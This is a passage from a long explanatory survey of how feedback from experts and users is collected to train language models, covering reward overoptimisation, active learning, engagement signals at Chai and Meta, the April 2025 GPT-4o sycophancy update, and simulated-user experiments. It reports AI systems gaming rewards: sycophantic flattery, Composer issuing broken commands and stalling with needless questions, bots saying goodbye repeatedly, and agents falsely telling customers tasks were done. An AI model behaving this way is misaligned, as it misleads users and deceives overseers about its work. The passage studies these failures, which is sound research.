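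The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained proxy reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. In one set of experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and each proxy learned from 90,000 examples. The main result, as summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), was that the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The shape of the curve changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get.

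Because a model replaced the evaluators, these experiments leave out the effect of errors in human judgement.

The DPO paper left open whether its method also suffered from over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from DPO training with automated judges. With a weak judge, some policies beat their starting version in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than 10%.

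*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists remedies that researchers have tried, including accounting for the reward model's uncertainty, merging several reward models and retraining the reward model on better data. The drift penalty also helps, but it slows good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Fresh judgements address the cause, because they cover the kind of reply the policy now writes.

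### Going back to the expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton tested how few expert judgements are needed when a policy is trained against a proxy that is updated along the way. They trained the policy, got written feedback from an expert on its latest work, used the feedback to update the proxy, and repeated the cycle. Large language models played the experts, so the reduction in expert judgements may not carry over to people.

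The researchers used two tasks with no checkable answer. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both tasks, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy.

To find out what was achievable, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

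The first method put the expert model's feedback into a rubric, a written marking guide for the proxy. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs. If the average score had dropped by more than one standard deviation, training stopped until the proxy had a new rubric. Stopping promptly mattered because the researchers found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

The second method trained the proxy itself to reproduce the expert's written assessments and scores. These proxies stayed reliable for longer, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

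| Proxy | Gain recovered for stories | Gain recovered for plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on assessments, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on assessments, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics were disappointing. For plans they did no better than the original proxy, and for stories nearly all the improvement came before the second rubric update. The method used most of its expert judgements to check for over-optimisation and choose between rubrics.

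The written part of the feedback was essential. When the researchers trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest budget, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the written comments alone did as well as one trained on both. If this also holds for human experts, developers could ask them to explain what is wrong with a story without worrying about whether they all use the scoring scale in the same way.

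Even the reduced numbers of judgements require a lot of work from people. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgements for stories. If each took ten minutes and experts were paid $50 an hour, they would take 500 hours and cost $25,000. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between repeated runs with the same data.

### Choosing what to ask

Developers can also make do with fewer judgements by asking only questions whose answers will be useful, an approach called active learning. To find what the reward model has not yet learned, they often train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Where these models disagree, the judgements collected so far are not enough to determine the answer.

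If half the members predict 90% and the other half 10%, a verdict would show which half is closer. One more verdict would add little in a close contest, where people are evenly split between two replies and all the members may correctly predict 50%.

Some uncertainty about scores doesn't matter. Suppose the plausible scores are 7 to 8 for reply A, 6.5 to 9 for reply B and 0 to 5 for reply C. The score for C is the least certain, but C cannot be the best reply. Comparing A with B is more useful because the answer could change which reply comes first.

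Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied active learning to real callers. Paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk called a telephone service that gave information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, a reward model estimated the probability that the caller would report success. If the estimate was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller for a rating and learned from it. Otherwise it used the model's prediction as the reward. At first the system asked after nearly every call, and the range narrowed to these limits over the first 50 calls.

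The researchers trained three policies on 850 calls each. Over the 2,550 calls, the system asked for 454 ratings, or one for every five or six. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success in 90.9% of calls, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every time. The reward model also allowed for careless ratings, whereas the comparison system treated every rating as accurate, so asking less often is unlikely to be the reason for the improvement.

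The researchers checked the model's predictions for the 2,096 calls where the system had not asked the caller. The model correctly classified essentially all the successful calls, but only 52% of the 204 that callers considered failures. As a result, the policy received a reward for about 100 calls that had left the caller dissatisfied.

For language models, the largest reported reductions in the number of judgements needed come from experiments with simulated evaluators. Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a small model, Gemini Nano, write 100 replies to each prompt, and compared ways of choosing two of them to judge. The most successful method, double Thompson sampling, picks a random member of an ensemble of ten and takes that member's top-scoring reply, then repeats this with other random members until it gets a different reply. Both replies therefore have some chance of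 being the best. This method needed about a tenth as many judgements to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Choosing the pair that the ensemble disagreed about most worked well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting replies that were clearly not the best.

A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro made all the judgements. Its predictions matched people's choices about 75% of the time. The language model never changed in this experiment, so the system improved only by picking the highest-scoring of 100 replies.

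The same group removed that last limitation in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They updated both the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter policy after every 64 verdicts. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt, and the group used an ensemble of 100 small networks to pick the pair whose outcome was least certain. For a prompt asking whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

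This system needed fewer than 20,000 verdicts to match one that learned from 200,000 verdicts on the starting model's replies. Part of that tenfold saving came from updating continuously, not from choosing better questions. The researchers also project that a million verdicts could match a billion, but this extends the slower method's curve to 5,000 times as many verdicts as they had data for. The evaluators were again simulated, and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlike real people's.

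Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses to have judged. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier work found that these make good training examples. With a language model as the judge, they got comparable or better results from as little as a sixth of the data. The approaches differ partly in purpose, since near-ties can refine a ranking, while pairs with a clear difference give a policy examples of what to do and what to avoid. Near-ties also take far more judgements to settle when the evaluators are human.

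Other tests found no reliable advantage in selecting which outputs to judge. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs selected by an uncertainty-based method, in models of up to seven billion parameters. The selected pairs did not produce reliably better policies, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in its general abilities. Ye and Benton also tried giving the expert the outputs that were hardest for the proxy to score, which worked no better than choosing at random. AI models made the judgements in all of these tests.

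Few studies have tested active learning with real evaluators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd workers' judgements of simulated movement tasks, and none of its active methods beat random selection. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose questions by ensemble disagreement, but found in tests with a simulated evaluator that this worsened performance on some tasks. Su and colleagues got the strongest result with people, but they studied a narrow service where most calls ended the same way. A tenfold reduction in the human judgements needed for open-ended conversation is therefore plausible but unproven.

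### When the verdict arrives late

A person may take a minute or a week to return a verdict, and the policy can change in the meantime. How much harm the delay does depends on what the verdict describes. If an evaluator preferred one reply to another, that remains true however much the policy changes, and a reward model can still learn from it. The verdict becomes less relevant, though, as the policy stops producing similar replies.

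Feedback used directly as reward goes out of date faster. COACH, for example, treats a positive signal as meaning "better than usual". If the signal arrives after hundreds of updates, the rated reply may now be worse than usual, and the update would make the policy worse.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep delays short by collecting judgements throughout training. They set a target for how many judgements should have arrived before the policy wrote its nth text:

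l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final total and T is the 2 million texts in a run. The schedule puts most of the work early, so three-quarters of the later judgements are due by the halfway point. Whenever evaluators fell behind, training paused. The system also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that evaluators always had work. In a run with 60,000 judgements, a queue of that length meant that verdicts were typically at least 33,000 texts out of date, or nearly 2% of the run.

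This worked, but the researchers did not recommend it. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a poor evaluator through quality checks, that person's judgements might already have been used to train the reward model. They also blamed the arrangement for their failure to notice that evaluators were rewarding summaries that mostly copied sentences from the original. They proposed working in batches instead, collecting judgements, training the reward model, and then training the policy with the reward model frozen before collecting more judgements. This slower schedule leaves time to check the judgements before using them.

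Evaluators who work at irregular hours also disrupt training. Christiano and colleagues wanted judgements to arrive quickly at first and then more slowly, but contractors gave them at uneven rates, so some stages of training got many judgements and others few. One simulated robot made erratic progress because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

Asghari and colleagues used their simulated evaluator to compare several schedules for collecting judgements. One system learned only from judgements of the starting model's replies. Another updated its policy after every 25,600 judgements and then collected judgements of the new policy's replies, and a third did the same after every 64. The second and third did much better than the first. More frequent batches generally help, but each one requires training the reward model and policy from scratch. Updating continuously avoids this,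 although earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal. They also found that continuous updates worked much better with a reward model than without one.

The simulated evaluator answered immediately, so each set of 64 questions could be based on all the previous answers. A developer who sends out a week's comparisons, thousands at once, has to choose them before seeing any results, and many may be nearly redundant. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing selection methods designed for batches, which would matter more with larger batches and longer waits for answers.

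## Training on the reactions of users after release

A chatbot with millions of users gets reactions all day without anyone paying for them. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase a question, say thanks, or leave. These reactions come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve and concern their real requests. But users choose whether to react, they follow no guidelines, and they often cannot check what the chatbot told them.

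### From a conversation to the next release

Companies that train on users' reactions follow roughly the same steps. They log each reply together with what the user did next, turn that behaviour into a label, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and discard labels that are unclear or harmful. They use the remaining labels to train a reward model or the policy itself, then A/B test the new version on a small share of users. If the results are good, they release it to everyone and use reactions to it as data for the next round.

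The main difficulty in training on user reactions is deciding whether a reaction means the reply was good or bad. A tenant who asks about a deposit, reads the reply and closes the window may have got what they needed or may have given up. Other kinds of reaction are also ambiguous, each in its own way.

| Signal | What counts as approval | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | The user presses it | Few people do, and they may be rewarding warmth |
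| Continued chatting | The user sends more messages | A complete answer can end the conversation |
| Retry button | The user does not ask for another reply | People also put up with poor replies |
| Follow-up message | Praise, or a question that builds on the reply | Someone has to interpret it, and people are polite |
| Return visits | The user comes back days later | Hard to trace to any one reply |

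Clear signals are also scarce in conversation. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The model classified 82% as having no explicit verdict, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used different categories for messages from the same collection, and counted about 36% of follow-ups as another attempt at the same request with some feedback and fewer than 2% as praise. The 36% is higher than *WILDREWARD*'s 17% partly because it includes people who merely refined their request. Either way, people who type a reaction are usually unhappy with something, unlike those who press a rating button, who are usually pleased.

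### Learning from single approvals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, but the Bradley–Terry model and DPO both need two replies to the same message. One solution is to train a reward model to predict the probability that a user will approve of a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) by keeping only one reply from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons and labelling it good or bad. When picking the better of two replies, a reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

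Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, trains the policy on single approvals without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method starts with how much more likely the policy has become to write a reply than the starting model was:

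g = ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The reference point, z, is the average of g over the policy's own replies, which is the KL divergence. The loss is then

approved reply: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(g − z)))

disapproved reply: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z − g)))

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U set the weight of approvals and disapprovals. Training therefore makes approved replies more likely, and disapproved ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

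Suppose β is 0.5 and both weights are 1. Before training, g and z are zero, so an approved reply has a loss of 0.5. If training makes that reply 20 times as likely, g rises to about 3. If z is 1, the loss falls to 0.27, but if the policy has drifted so far that z is also 3, the loss stays at about 0.5. The policy therefore lowers the loss only by learning what distinguishes the approved reply from its other replies.

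Calculating z exactly would mean generating new replies throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt and averaging g over these mismatched pairs. They set the estimate to zero if it is negative.

The two weights correct for an imbalance between approvals and disapprovals. The researchers recommend choosing them so that the approvals' total weight is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the disapprovals. If users approve four replies in five, a developer could leave λ_D at 1 and set λ_U between about 2.7 and 4. In one test, the researchers discarded 90% of the approved replies used to train a seven-billion-parameter model, and the model still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on the full data.

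KTO also gives less weight than the DPO type of loss to labels that strongly contradict what the policy has learned. When β(g − z) is −5 for an approved reply, the DPO type of loss pushes almost as hard as it can, while KTO pushes only about 3% as hard as it does for a reply at the reference point. This limits the harm when people press the wrong button, but it can also keep correct feedback from changing the policy. For example, if training has made a false legal claim much more likely, a few thumbs-down from lawyers will have little effect on it.

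Across models with one to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, with GPT-4 judging most of the replies. On a test of school mathematics, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. The researchers made the single labels for these experiments by splitting up existing comparisons, so the results show that KTO can learn without pairs, but not how well it learns from the small, self-selected group of people who click thumbs up or thumbs down in a public chatbot.

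### Chai and longer conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment in which researchers used the app's logs to make its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, that the researchers had trained further on novels and other literature.

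The researchers labelled replies automatically. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures. In another, a reply failed if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels and left the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. Whenever a user wrote a message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

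Irvine and colleagues report that the method made conversations up to 70% longer than they were with the same chatbot and no reward model. In a separate test, they gave groups of new users three different reward models and measured how many people were still using the app after 30 days, relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
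|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Conversation length and retention both measure engagement, and length is quicker to measure, so a company might easily have used it as a stand-in for retention and chosen this model.

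Explicit ratings helped less. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Since most ratings are four stars, the useful information is in the few low ones.

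Conversation length also depends on things other than what the replies say. When the researchers delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

The paper still contains placeholders where some figures should be, so its finer comparisons deserve caution. The large effects are more convincing because they come from randomly assigning real users, with at least 10,000 people in each group of the retention tests. They show that a reward model can learn to hold people's attention. The researchers did not measure whether users were better off. The same labels would be a poor choice for a chatbot that advises tenants, since a conversation in which a tenant got a full answer and left would count as a failure.

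### Meta's hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They found that when the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more.

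Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from users. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

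They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version also used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
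|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Only the hearts measure what users thought, because the helpfulness score comes from a reward model and the safety figures come from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million replies from the first version and 1,280 from the last. The significance tests treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

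The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

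Chai's labels penalized ending a conversation, while Meta's heart reactions rewarded it. In both cases, the pressure came from when the signal tends to appear, not from users asking for longer or shorter conversations.

Training on hearts also worked against safety, because people rarely give one to a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias. At the highest weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%, so their description of the trained models as maintaining helpfulness and safety is too generous. The score fell much less at the lower weight, which they considered the better balance.

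### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a released chatbot becoming worse after training that included user feedback. The update made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

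The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a second, longer account, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, newer data, and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

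OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment makes the explanation plausible, because giving heart reactions a small weight was enough to change the model's tone and lower its helpfulness score.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

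The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people use the product. If users like being agreed with, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the test, so catching this kind of failure requires a check that measures something other than approval.

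OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight is hard because, as Han and colleagues found, very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much more difficult to predict from individual replies than hearts.

### Live training in coding tools

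Some of the most detailed accounts of live training in 2026 come from companies that make coding tools. Cursor described its five-hour training cycle for Composer in March, according to Daily Dose of DS. Cursor says it trains on real users because the person directing Composer is much harder to simulate than the computer running its commands, and simulating the person introduces errors.

The reported gains are small but come from real use. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time. Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing broken commands, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits that users could reject.

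In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud wrote, rather than on whether they approved of its suggestions. When the model suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text immediately before and after that point. It then tracks what the developer puts in the gap, whether they accept the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Once the developer moves on, the code left in the gap becomes the answer the model should have given. A language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and another check removes unsuitable examples.

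The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Each example contains a full correction that the developer wrote for their own purposes. Dong and colleagues argue that the method works because developers are responsible for the result. Developers can also run the code to check that it works. Someone asking a chatbot about tenancy law usually can't test the answer this way and rarely rewrites it.

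### Learning from what people write next

A user's follow-up message can explain what was wrong with a reply, so it is the closest thing in ordinary conversation to a developer's correction. Two projects have trained models on such messages from WildChat. Both trained offline, on stored conversations, so no user reacted to a model that had learned from these messages.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, a model reads a user's complaint and rewrites the reply, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, they kept the users' messages from conversations with ChatGPT but had Llama write new replies. As a result, many complaints in the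 training data were originally about ChatGPT's replies rather than Llama's.

OpenAI's o3 model judged Llama's replies against ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. But a version that rewrote replies without seeing the users' comments won 46.3%, so the comments account for only about six of the nearly 20 points gained. Ten people also judged 50 replies each and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

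Most of the gain from training on users' complaints depended on filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original reply, along with other poor examples. The model gained 23.4 points in the o3 comparison with this filter and only 2.5 without it. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten. The researchers also report better results on mathematics and science questions, but there the users were simulated and only pointed out which step was wrong.

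Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model called WildReward. A language model sorted users' reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers told it to choose the neutral middle level when in doubt. They then reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns, and dropped the remaining neutral cases. This left 186,000 replies, each with a level from 1 to 4.

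The reward model learns the probability that a reply deserves more than each level and adds these up:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. These scores can be compared across conversations, whereas a model trained on pairs learns only which of two replies to the same message is better.

People often react angrily when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if refusing was right. A language model searched for such cases and corrected about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the final dataset. Without these corrections, the reward model learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. Its accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%.

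On standard tests for reward models, WildReward performed about as well as models trained on people's comparisons. It did especially well when the better answer was correct but less polished, and worse on some older tests. Using it to train Llama-3.1-8B raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6 when the model kept generating new replies for WildReward to score during training. When all the replies came from the starting model, the average rose only to 58.6. The results show that stored reactions contain useful information about quality, but because the scores came from automated judges and answer keys, they cannot show whether users would like the new model better.

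### When thanks become lessons

In both projects, models learned from a fixed set of reactions. When a model keeps learning after release, each update affects the next day's work and the reactions to it, so its mistakes also affect later training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this over 127 training runs lasting up to a year. Language models or fixed scripts played all the users, so the results concern simulated reactions.

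In each run, a small language model (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Kongsilp measured progress on 50 separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

The runs differed mainly in the signal used to choose the lessons. Some used the true outcome, which a real service would not know, and others used the model's own judgement. Kongsilp also built a separate small model to read the user's reaction. This model stayed fixed during each run and went through three versions. The plain users in the early experiments said one of a few fixed sentences or stayed silent. The more realistic users could also be vague, move on without comment, or give up politely.

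| What chose the lessons | Simulated users | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement plus the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
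| Reaction reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models trained on their own judgments of their work improved for about a week and then declined. In five runs of one year each, where the models also received the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model trained on true outcomes for a year finished at 61.

The average for version 2 of the reader combines two very different results. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of them, a simulated shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Each of the three collapsed runs had trained on one to three examples like this on the first night.

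A few failed attempts could do so much damage because the runs had little else to learn from. Runs that used a reader learned from at most six examples on the first night, so one failure could make up most of that night's training. Across all three versions of the reader, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

Version 3 first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, then whether it was positive. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, compared with 15.8% for version 2. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye. Because version 3 was more cautious, the other four runs learned only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, the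 four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, and Kongsilp does not know why the scores fell.

Over the first two weeks, runs whose lessons included a larger share of failures generally ended with lower scores. The correlation across 97 runs was −0.81, but it is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first-night results are better evidence, since every run started at about the same level.

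The shopping task was also very simple, and the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products they chose hardly improved. The collapsed models bought something in 4%. Kongsilp also wrote the simulated users and included a near copy of the loafers goodbye in the instructions for labelling version 3's training data. A larger model with millions of users would not train on six conversations a night, so it is unlikely to collapse this way, but it could still learn the same mistake more gradually.

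### What a reaction cannot contain

WebShop's users always knew whether they had got the right product. In the last experiment, Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a simulated customer service test in which an AI agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the database.

Version 3 of the reader correctly detected that these customers were satisfied and had thanked the agent. But the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that version 3 accepted as training examples. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect and all they had needed. After 30 days of training on such conversations, the larger model's success rate on test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%.

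Part of that fall has another cause, because models trained only on true successes also got worse, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of their training examples came from airline tasks, and they lost ability elsewhere. The customers' thanks had their clearest effect on the airline tasks, where the larger models trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on reactions finished at 2%.

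A more accurate reader of user reactions would not have helped. Suppose an agent handles 100 booking cancellations, completes 20, and tells all 100 customers that everything is done. Because the customers all see the same message, whether the cancellation succeeded does not affect who says thank you. If 30 customers do, about six of them will have had their booking cancelled and about 24 will not. A reader that recognises every sincere thank-you will pick out those 30 conversations, about 80% of which are failures.

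Information theory has a general form of this point, called the data-processing inequality. If the outcome can affect a reaction only through what the user saw, then

I(outcome; reaction) ≤ I(outcome; what the user saw)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Interpreting the reaction is one more step in the same chain, so it can lose information about the outcome but never add any.

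Users can show approval more often after failures than after successes. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. This is probably partly because the right answer to some airline tasks is a refusal, for example when a customer wants something the rules forbid. For shop orders, approval was more common after success: the reader detected it after 50% of successes and 6% of failures.

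Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and combining other reactions with evidence that someone can verify. Some of that evidence may come from what the user does later, such as returning a product or calling again about a flight that was supposed to be cancelled. By then the user has seen something that was hidden during the conversation, so the new reaction can provide information that the original thanks did not.

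## Disagreement and error among evaluators

Some evaluators make mistakes because they lack information, like a customer who thanks an agent for a cancellation that never happened. Evaluators who have all the relevant information also make mistakes, and they contradict each other and sometimes themselves. Researchers often call all of this noise, but the word covers four problems that affect training differently.

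Suppose 100 evaluators compare the careful and overconfident replies about the tenant's deposit, and 40 choose the overconfident one. Those 40 votes look the same in the data, but they have different causes. Some evaluators pressed the wrong button. Some mistook confidence for knowledge, as people often do. Some understood both replies and just wanted a short answer. A few belong to a campaign to make chatbots side with tenants regardless of the law.

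| Cause | Effect on training | Do more judgements help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Small preferences disappear and large ones look smaller | Yes, at a price |
| Bias that most evaluators share | The policy learns the bias | No |
| Different tastes or values | The policy suits the majority | They measure the split but don't resolve it |
| Bad faith | The policy moves where the attacker wants | Only if they come from honest people |

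### What random slips cost

Suppose 60% of people really prefer the careful reply, but evaluators record the opposite of what they think in a share e of cases. The share of recorded verdicts in favour of the careful reply is then

0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e

If evaluators mistakenly choose the response they like less 30% of the time, a true 60/40 preference appears as 54/46, and the lead shrinks from 20 points to 8. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so the lead disappears when e is 50%.

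Evaluator error shrinks the observed lead of the preferred response, and a smaller lead takes more verdicts to detect. If people had no preference, the observed share would fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of 50% in 95% of samples of n verdicts. Detecting a 60% share requires a margin of 10 points, or about 96 verdicts, while detecting a 54% share requires a margin of 4 points, or about 600. If each verdict has probability e of being reversed by error, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 30% reduces a 60% share to 54%, so it takes 6.25 times as many verdicts to detect.

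| Share of verdicts flipped | What a 60/40 preference looks like | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60/40 | 96 |
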